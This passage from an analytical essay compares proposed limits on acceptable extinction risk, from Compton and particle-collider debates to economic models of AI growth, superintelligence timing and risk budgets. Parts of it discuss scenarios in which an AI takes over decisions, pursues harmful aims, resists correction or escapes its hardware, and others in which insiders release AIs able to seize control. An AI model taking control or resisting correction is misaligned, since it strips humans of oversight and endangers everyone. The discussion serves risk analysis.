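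The supposed limit comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk turned out to be slightly less. Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced this number. The 1946 report contains no probability, as the physicist Adrian Kent noted in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). In the 1970s Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked him about the number in 2000, Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

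It isn't clear that Compton ever stated the limit of three in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of his quotes in Buck's article repeat, almost word for word, a memoir he had published in 1956, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. But Kent found no sign that Compton ever corrected the article, which had him gambling with the human race, and infers that Compton probably did state the limit. Buck's article also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This suggests he would accept no risk at all, which fits badly with a limit of three in a million.

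Later writers have changed the figure from three in a million to one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Horgan gives the smaller figure, and so does *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a news report on the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of superintelligence.

If the story is true, Compton would have accepted about 7,000 expected deaths, in a world of about 2.3 billion people in 1945, to build the bomb before Germany did. This was one official's judgment of what was reasonable in a world war, and he did not ask the people whose lives he was risking. Others disagreed. Before the underwater bomb tests of 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, who admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, wrote that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very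 weak to an outsider.

### Kent on particle colliders

A better-documented case concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In 1999 some people feared that its collisions might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and stars do not explode as often as they would if strangelets were turning them into strange matter. The groups used these facts to calculate upper bounds on the chance of disaster during RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

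Arnon Dar and his colleagues used the stars as evidence and got a bound of 1 in 50 million, which they called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. Wit Busza's group used the Moon as evidence, and its most cautious bound was 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought the government clearly would not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and he argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population.

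The physicists had also misread their own numbers. Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each, so their bound was consistent with a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time. Busza's group at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the first version of the group's paper.

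Kent's figures of 120 and 60,000 are easy to misuse because they are upper bounds, not estimates. All of the evidence was consistent with zero risk, as the accepted theory predicted. Kent complained that the bounds could not reassure anyone by themselves, and he did not assess whether the theory alone was good enough.

Kent then worked out two limits of his own. British radiation policy required the yearly risk from some accidents at nuclear waste sites to stay below 1 in a million, and such accidents would typically kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times that, so he divided the limit by a billion and got 10⁻¹⁵ a year. To include future people, he assumed that ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next billion years and live to 100. This gives 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as are at stake today, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

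Kent offered the second limit as a crude starting point, and its assumptions about the next billion years are guesses. The weakness of the first limit is less obvious. Its factor of a billion comes entirely from treating the radiation rule as a limit on the number of deaths. But the rule protects a small group of the most exposed people, and it can also be read as a limit on individual risk. On that reading, the limit would still be 1 in a million a year if it were extended to everyone on Earth.

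Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of human extinction from an asteroid. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity. Kent put the natural risk at roughly 1 in a billion a year, after allowing for the chance that people would survive. Russell's testimony relies on the same idea. Ziosi and colleagues report that European transport regulators use a similar principle when they require a new system to add no more risk than the best existing ones. But a new transport system usually replaces an old one, whereas a collider or an AI model adds its risk to that of asteroids. Kent compared the test to an industry defending the 10,000 deaths it causes each year on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes. Asteroid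 impacts may also be avoidable, since astronomers can look for asteroids and engineers may be able to deflect them.

Kent accepted that his limits leave out the benefits of an experiment, and that counting them might justify a looser limit. He thought laboratories should at least agree on an acceptable risk before they propose a dangerous experiment, and should involve experts who have no stake in it.

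### Samples from Mars

Space agencies agreed on a numerical limit ahead of missions to bring rocks back from Mars. Planners have to consider the small chance that the samples contain living organisms that could harm life on Earth. In 2012 a panel of the European Science Foundation recommended keeping the probability of releasing even one unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres or more across below 1 in a million. Earlier planning had used 0.2 micrometres, about the size of the smallest bacteria. The panel chose a smaller size because viruses and other particles that carry genes can be much smaller than bacteria.

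This limit applies to the chance of a leak, and a leak would almost certainly do no harm. For a catastrophe to follow, Mars would have to have life, the particle would have to contain some of it, and the organism would have to survive on Earth and spread faster than anyone could stop it. If the chance of all this happening after a leak were also 1 in a million, the risk of catastrophe would be 1 in a trillion. Engineers can test seals and containers, so they may be able to show that they meet the limit. But they cannot measure the probabilities of the later steps, and the limit is only weak evidence of how much extinction risk the panel would have accepted.

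For AI, the closest equivalent would be a limit on the chance that a model escapes from the computers it runs on. Such a limit would work less well, because an escaped AI could act on its own plans and because companies deliberately release their models to the public.

### The limits side by side

Some of these limits are yearly and others apply to a single test, mission or technology. The table converts them all to the chance of extinction over ten years, assuming that any one-off risk falls within that time. It also gives the expected deaths among eight billion people. The top row is the risk that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI.

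| Limit | As stated | Chance over ten years | Expected deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2 percent in total | 1 in 50 | 160 million |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million for the bomb | 1 in 333,000 | 24,000 |
| Mars samples | 1 in a million for a leak | far below 1 in a million | far below 8,000 |
| Russell (looser) | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
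| Dar's bound for RHIC | 1 in 50 million for ten years | 1 in 50 million | 160 |
| Russell (stricter) and the asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Fewer than one expected death | 1 in 8 billion per project | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00008 |
| Kent, with future people | 10⁻²² a year | 10⁻²¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

The top and bottom rows differ by about nineteen orders of magnitude. Seven of these arise because Kent counts people who have not been born. Another seven separate his radiation limit from Russell's looser one, although they started from similar risks. Kent divided a 1 in a million risk by a billion to allow for the extra deaths, while Russell divided a 1 in 10 million risk by ten.

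The remaining five lie between Russell and Aaronson and have more to do with benefits. Aaronson hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers, which could make a 2 percent risk worth taking. Russell's comparison with reactors and asteroids doesn't allow for a benefit that large. Compton's figure also makes more sense as a risk accepted to win a war than as a general rule.

Better tests of AI models would not bring these limits closer together, because the gaps come from disagreements about whose lives count and what the technology is worth. Hubinger's estimate exceeds every limit in the table, so anyone who shares it would find the risk too high whichever limit they chose. A total risk of 0.01 percent would meet Aaronson's limit but exceed the looser of Russell's limits, even if it were spread evenly over the rest of the century, so someone with that estimate has to choose between them.

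## The argument for accepting some extinction risk

The loosest of these limits, 2 percent, allows for how much good AI might do. The case for accepting a risk of that size usually runs like this:

1. Advanced AI could bring very large benefits, including new knowledge, wealth and cures for diseases.
2. Doing without it is also dangerous. People will keep dying of causes that AI might have prevented, and other threats to civilisation will remain.
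3. Waiting would not bring the same benefits at a much lower risk.
4. Some probability of catastrophe is therefore worth accepting.

The conclusion depends on the claim about waiting, which often goes unstated. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. Someone who prefers a 10 percent risk to never having advanced AI would still do better to wait, unless the harm from the delay outweighed the reduction in risk.

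### The Faust parameter

In his February 2023 essay *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. These include what came before the Big Bang and how consciousness works. The term refers to the German legend of Faust, who sells his soul to the devil in return for knowledge. Aaronson wrote that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02", but he would not want the answers if everyone died immediately after hearing them.

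Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, had other reasons for letting the research continue. He argues that anti-nuclear activists in the 1970s and 1980s, who felt certain they were protecting the world, made reactors slow and expensive to build, which pushed countries towards fossil fuels and worsened climate change. He had also been pessimistic about war, the climate and liberal democracy since before the recent progress in AI, and wanted to see whether AI could help.

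The nuclear example shows that stopping a technology can do serious harm. But countries that gave up on reactors can still build them, whereas extinction would be permanent.

Some readers mistook the 2 percent risk Aaronson would accept for his estimate of the danger, so he gave that estimate separately in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He saw about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in causing human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had thought some kind of existential catastrophe in the coming century was much more than 2 percent likely. He concluded that research should go ahead "with extreme caution".

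His estimate is low partly because he doubts that a very intelligent AI would pursue a destructive aim without questioning it. He believes education has generally improved people's goals as well as their abilities. The same may not be true of AI, since a machine could understand moral philosophy well and not care about it.

The danger he expects is about the most he would accept, so a much higher estimate would presumably change his conclusion. In a later essay, *AI safety*, he wrote that a pause is "urgently called for" under the assumptions of people who fear powerful AI will develop dangerous aims, but that he did not yet share those assumptions.

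### How much risk faster growth would justify

Aaronson did not derive his 2 percent from anything. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by Charles Jones of Stanford University, uses the methods by which economists value people's lives. Jones supposes that each year of running an advanced AI would raise consumption per person by 10 percent, about five times the growth rate in the United States over the past 150 years, but would also bring a 1 percent chance of human extinction. He calls this 1 percent figure, and an alternative of 2 percent, "completely made up". A planner who wants to maximise people's expected wellbeing then chooses how many years to run the AI.

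Before running the AI for another year, the planner compares the extra growth with the lives at risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing that year therefore costs about 6 percent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 percent the extra growth would add. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the cost rises to about 12 percent, which exceeds the gain, so the planner never starts the AI.

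At a 1 percent risk, the planner starts using the AI but eventually stops. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth. This happens when v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk.

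How soon the planner reaches that point depends on γ (gamma), a measure of the curvature of the utility function. This function describes how much wellbeing people get from a given level of consumption. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. A year of life then gains value so slowly that consumption has to rise 55-fold before the planner stops. This takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction reaches 33 percent. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before. The planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when the total risk has reached 2 percent.

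When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, however large wealth becomes. With γ at 2, an average American's wellbeing today is 6 by Jones's figures, on a scale where death is 0 and the ceiling is 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, a planner offered infinite wealth tomorrow would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, that growth would provide about half of the gain anyway, so the limit falls to about 7 percent. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing, and many economists assume a higher γ.

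Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner are more cautious. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they argue that growth could explode only if AI took over the major decisions in business and government, because human managers and officials would slow everything else down. The largest benefits would therefore require people to give up control. The AI might have harmful aims from the start, or it might begin well, go wrong later and resist correction. Their formula for the probability of doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where:

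- p₁ is the chance that someone builds an AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over
- p₃ is the chance that its aims are wrong when it does
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good aims would resist correction if it later went wrong.

Setting all four to 50 percent gives a 19 percent chance of doom.

Jones's planner can switch the AI off, but nobody could do so after a takeover. Growiec and Prettner allow for a risk of extinction that continues indefinitely. Even a constant 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year would give humanity an average of only 1,000 more years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner who cannot reduce the risk to zero may prefer not to build the AI, unless wellbeing has no upper limit.

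This is a good reply to anyone who would risk extinction for wealth, but a weaker one to the rest of the argument, because the model measures benefits by consumption and leaves out extinction risks unrelated to AI. It also omits the benefit of longer lives, which matters far more than wealth in Jones's results.

### Longer lives

In the second part of his paper, Jones supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. All the extinction risk now comes at the moment people start using the AI, and the table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

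| Curvature (γ) | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, longer lives raise the highest acceptable extinction risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Each extra year adds wellbeing of its own, so longer lives avoid the ceiling that limits the benefit of extra money. By Jones's formula, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent, so nearly all of the 29 percent comes from medical advances.

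If programs that only design drugs could deliver most of the extra years of life, people would not have to risk extinction to get them. The case for going on to build superintelligence would then rest on the gains in wealth, which justify accepting much less risk. Jones's model can't separate longer lives from greater wealth, because in it a single AI supplies both.

The limits also depend on how much the planner cares about the distant future. For infinite wealth with γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, since extinction would destroy more of what the planner values. As the weight on the future approaches that on the present, the limit falls towards zero. But if AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example from Jones, the number of births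 each year stays the same and AI doubles how long people live. A planner who adds up all the years of life would then accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

Many people would refuse that coin toss. One reason could be that they think extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference, and that taking it into account could lower the limits.

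### Whether happy AIs count as a benefit

Jones counts only human wellbeing. If AIs can be happy and can exist in far greater numbers than people, counting their wellbeing too could make the benefits large enough to outweigh almost any risk to humans. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that some people at AI companies may reason this way. He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is.

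Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarian employees might think this would deprive future AIs of too much happiness, and might release AIs capable of taking control. He calls the employees' influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government may eventually need to block it.

Hendrycks's evidence that this would happen is fairly thin. He lists friendships, marriages and past jobs that connect company staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Social ties do not show what someone would do in that situation, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. He also cites a guess by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior,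 and about 5 percent because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive.

Hendrycks's objection about who benefits is stronger. People are unlikely to accept a risk of death if the benefits would go to someone else. But this objection doesn't apply to Jones's planner. Total utilitarianism doesn't always favour taking the risk, either. A utilitarian who doubts that AIs can be happy has strong reason to protect the enormous number of humans who might live in future, and might tolerate less risk than almost anyone else.

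Hendrycks proposes replacing utilitarianism with a theory called Eigenism, in which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This gives humans a reason not to let AIs replace them. It might also give them a reason to care little about strangers in other countries, which would be a serious drawback.

### Launching now, later or never

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as others have. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

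Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which allows a risk of up to about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would be about 33 percent.

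The 97 percent figure comes from comparing launching immediately with never launching, and Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk. He points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, even though the gamble would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

His paper is more useful on when to launch. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die during each year of delay, but safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent, which roughly balances the deaths. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year's relative gain is 10 percent and waiting is clearly better.

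*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays in the table for a case in which later years of life count as much as earlier ones. The last column is derived from those delays.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best delay if the risk is now 20 percent | Best delay if the risk is now 50 percent | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | 20 or 50 percent |
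| 10 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1 percent |

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the acceptable level of risk depends on how quickly research reduces the danger. If research halves the danger every year, launching at a risk much above 3 percent is a mistake. If research achieves almost nothing, people now alive would do best to launch at a 50 percent risk. Nobody knows which of the table's rates of progress is closest to the truth.

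The best delay also changes if people care less about years in the far future. If each year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, it becomes 2.6 years in the 8-month case. With a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, and then pausing before its release, often for months or a few years, and for longer if safety tests go badly. He thinks poorly designed pauses could do more harm than good, because work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and a temporary halt could become permanent.

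The best launch date isn't the same for everyone. An 85-year-old probably can't wait ten years for a cure, though a child can, and people who are poor or ill have less to lose from a gamble. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best date earlier. He rejects the opposing view, that people gain little from living much beyond seventy, on the grounds that old age would no longer mean poor health.

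Häggström regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's main weakness is that it leaves out much of what people now alive want, including many people's hope that humanity will continue after they die. Bostrom discusses grandparents who would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks younger people's concern for their elderly relatives roughly cancels this out. No similar wish cancels out the hope that humanity will continue. Bostrom says his analysis covers only part of the question, and in 2003 he argued that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations.

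Someone who wanted only to prevent extinction would wait much longer. Deaths from old age would no longer count against a delay, and only other threats to the species would. As Growiec and Prettner report, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 6, with some 10 percentage points of that from AI. The remainder is slightly less than 0.1 percent a year. If the AI risk starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is about 30 years, and the risk at launch is less than 1 percent. (This assumes that research keeps up the same pace for three decades, which may be optimistic.)

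Better medicine could bring the two answers closer together. Bostrom notes that if doctors could soon slow age-related decline by 90 percent without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for it would harm people now alive less than waiting 10 years does today. Anyone who wants superintelligence mainly for its cures therefore has a reason to fund research on ageing first.

### Paying to reduce the risk

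Governments and companies can also try to speed up safety research by spending more on it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the risk from AI with the risk from Covid-19. During the pandemic, the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to address a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

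American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that measure, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could reasonably spend 5 to 10 percent of their income each year to remove it.

But money may not remove all of the risk. In Jones's main example, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. He finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which by his formula would cut the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. He gives no weight to future generations in this example, and counting them would justify spending more.

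These results are consistent with his earlier ones. His planner would accept a 4.9 percent risk for faster growth when γ is 2, but would still spend nearly a sixth of GDP to reduce a 1 percent risk. Britain's ALARP duty is similar because it requires operators to keep reducing risks that are already tolerable.

The least certain number in the calculation is how much spending would reduce the risk, and Jones tries a wide range of values for it. The best level of spending averages more than 8 percent of GDP. In most cases the planner should spend at least 1 percent, or about $850 a year for each American. The planner should spend nothing in some cases, mostly those where the risk is low and spending would do little to reduce it.

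## The argument for accepting none

Jones and Bostrom both treat extinction as a very large loss that a large enough gain can outweigh. People who would accept no risk of extinction think this is a mistake. Their argument has four premises:

1. Humanity cannot recover from extinction.
2. Small chances of extinction, taken again and again, add up to near certainty.
3. No finite benefit makes up for the loss of everything.
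4. People can wait, so nobody has to take the risk now.

Extinction is permanent, but that alone doesn't rule out risking it, since every driver takes some chance of dying, which is also permanent. The reason for humanity to be more careful with its survival than drivers are with theirs has to come from the claims about repetition, benefits and waiting.

### Harm and ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases its case on a distinction between harm and ruin, which for a species means extinction. A gambler who loses half their money can win it back, but one who loses all of it has nothing left to bet.

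"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) would let governments weigh costs against benefits when damage would stay local, because people can recover and learn from mistakes. It would forbid an action that might ruin the whole planet, however small the probability seems, unless the action's supporters provide enough evidence for "scientific near-certainty about its safety".

Small amounts of nuclear power pass the paper's test because a meltdown damages one region and engineers have studied such accidents at length, but genetically modified crops fail because they can spread and interbreed with wild plants. Biologists objected strongly to the verdict on crops. The Parrott Lab, a plant science group at the University of Georgia, complained that the paper "totally ignores biological realities and constraints". A more sympathetic review, *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and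 GMOs* (2014), found the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and "biologically naive".

The dispute over crops shows a weakness in the rule. Once someone classifies a technology as a possible cause of ruin, its benefits and the size of the risk no longer matter, so a far-fetched story about famine can have the same effect as a likely one. AI probably fits the classification better than crops do, since companies copy the same model to millions of users and any dangerous flaw would be in all the copies at once. But someone who thinks AI could never take control would dispute the classification, just as the biologists did over crops.

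Taleb and colleagues are more persuasive about uncertainty. They argue that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious about ruin, because if a model is wrong, the true risk may be large. The same reasoning applies to AI forecasts. Someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 0.01 percent and 10 percent should put the risk at about 5 percent, almost all of which comes from the higher estimate.

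### How repeated risks add up

During the Cold War, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette in *Nuclear War*. Someone who plays once a day with a 600-chambered revolver has only about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month, but will almost certainly be dead within ten years. Adding chambers would only delay the death, and Hellman thought that halving the number of warheads would likewise leave nuclear war inevitable in the long run.

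If each release of a new AI model has a probability *p* of causing extinction, given that humanity survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 percent per release, the chance of survival is 50.3 percent after 34 releases and 49.3 percent after 35, so extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release. At 1 in 10,000, that point comes at the 6,932nd release, and at 1 in a million, after about 693,000.

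Häggström uses this sum to warn against a misuse of Aaronson's Faust parameter. Aaronson's 2 percent was the most risk he would accept from AI as a whole. If OpenAI treated it as the limit for one model, the same limit would presumably apply to its next model and to every model its competitors release. A few dozen releases could then take the total risk past 50 percent.

There is a good objection to arguments of this kind, which is that the odds don't stay the same. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", and he was wrong. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) points out that war was less likely in 1963 than in 1962 precisely because the Cuban missile crisis had come so close to causing one. A frightening accident with one AI model might similarly make companies more careful with the next. (The risk could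 also rise, since new models are usually more capable than old ones.)

This is a reason to doubt forecasts of certain doom, but it doesn't justify a limit of 2 percent per release. The limit is a permission, not a forecast, so a company could take a 2 percent risk even after allowing for everything people have learned from earlier releases. If companies always took the full 2 percent, the chance of survival would fall below half at the 35th release, as in the earlier calculation.

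*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the limit on extinction risk has to be set at zero now, because anyone who accepts such a risk once will be open to good reasons for accepting another, and can always put off a plan to stop later.

### A budget for the total

People can also set a limit above zero now, provided that it caps the total risk. In *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*, Ord calls zero risk "an impossible target" and proposes a "strict risk budget over our entire future". If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. But if each century's risk were a tenth lower than the last (1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be above 90 percent.

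This works because the sum of a shrinking series can stay below a fixed limit. The Strategist cites a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth every year, the total chance over all time is about 5 percent.

Suppose people want to keep the total risk from all AI releases under 2 percent. They could allow 1 percent for the first release and halve the limit for each later one, or they could start at 0.2 percent and reduce the limit by a tenth each time. Either way, the total stays under 2 percent. The table compares these two approaches with a fixed limit.

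| Release | Total risk so far if every release may carry 2 percent | Limit for this release if the limit halves each time | Limit for this release if it falls by a tenth each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| 10th | 18 percent | 1 in 51,200 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 35th | 51 percent | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 1 in 18,000 |
| 100th | 87 percent | 1 in 6 × 10³¹ | 1 in 17 million |

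Halving the limit with each release keeps the total down, but the limit soon becomes absurdly small. By the 100th release it is below the 10⁻³⁰ chance that Häggström would ignore when taking a taxi. The slower series is more workable, though it is five times stricter at the start. The early models also don't need to have the largest share. If later models are more dangerous and more useful, it would make sense to save most of the budget for them.

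All companies would also have to share one budget. If five companies each had their own 2 percent, the total could approach 10 percent. But under a shared budget, a company that releases a risky model early uses up budget that its competitors might have needed. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, sets a total budget but divides it among the datasets, hardware and models that make up an AI system. A company could keep every system within such a budget and still create a large total risk over many releases.

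The series of draws from the urn might also end. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that a company trying to build superintelligence hopes that a safe one would protect people from then on, with no more draws. If that is right, the total risk might be 2 percent. But that requires the first success to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system, which would itself take a great deal of power.

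Repetition therefore rules out a fixed risk limit that companies can apply to each new model indefinitely, but it doesn't rule out a limit above zero on the total risk. A limit per model makes sense only as a share of that total, and someone has to track how much of the total has been used.

### Staking everything

The claim that no finite benefit is large enough to justify the risk would lead to a goal of zero risk even if there were only one release. The blogger Scott Alexander comes close to making this claim in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), a reply to Aaronson's comparison between AI and nuclear power. Alexander agrees that opponents of nuclear power did more harm than good, but he thinks AI is different because so much is at stake in a single bet.

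He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet any amount on a coin flip once a day, double or nothing, and guesses right 75 percent of the time. Each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average, so betting everything every day gives the largest average winnings. But after five days, a gambler who does this has a 76 percent chance of being broke. After 40 days, the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 100,000.

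A gambler following the Kelly criterion, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, would bet half each time. Winning 30 of the 40 flips, the typical result, would leave the gambler with about $187,000. Alexander's lesson is never to bet everything at once, however good the odds. Most technologies put only part of the world at stake, so people should bet on them often and accept some losses. If ten technologies like nuclear power each had even odds of going well, some people would die in accidents and nearly everyone else would be better off. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone would still be alive is 1 in 1,024.

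Alexander doesn't conclude that the acceptable risk is zero. He notes that even the first vaccination had some tiny chance of creating a germ that killed everybody, and he finds the idea of a world that never tries to build AI "pretty depressing".

His reluctance is sensible, because a strict reading of the Kelly criterion would forbid the vaccination. Under the formula, a gambler should never stake everything unless they are sure to win. It measures the value of money by its logarithm, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so going broke counts as infinitely bad. The gambler's example doesn't prove that ruin is infinitely bad, because that assumption is built into the formula.

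Taleb and colleagues argue that any chance of extinction outweighs gains that are "necessarily finite". They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, and because extinction lasts forever, they count its harm as infinite. But humanity would not have lasted forever. Even if people leave the Earth, the stars will eventually burn out, so extinction destroys an enormous but finite future. And if harms count for as long as they last, benefits should too. A technology that permanently lowered the risk of extinction would provide a benefit for just as long.

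Treating extinction as an infinite harm also makes the calculation useless. Any chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so a 1 in a trillion risk of extinction comes out exactly as bad as a 1 in 2 risk. Someone who reasoned this way would have no grounds for choosing the safer of two risky plans, which is surely not what Taleb and colleagues want.

Proponents of accepting no risk have a weaker but more defensible claim, that destroying everything is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the survivors of a partial disaster can rebuild. This is more plausible than the assumption in Jones's model that the harm is proportional to the share destroyed. It lowers the risk worth taking, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

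### How long people could wait

If delay did no harm, people could wait until the risk was as low as research could make it, and nobody would need to argue about infinities. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that delay does almost no harm, though he begins with what looks like a case against it.

He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them prevents more than 10 trillion potential lives. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

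Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying space colonization by a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, waiting ten years is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by 1 in 100 million.

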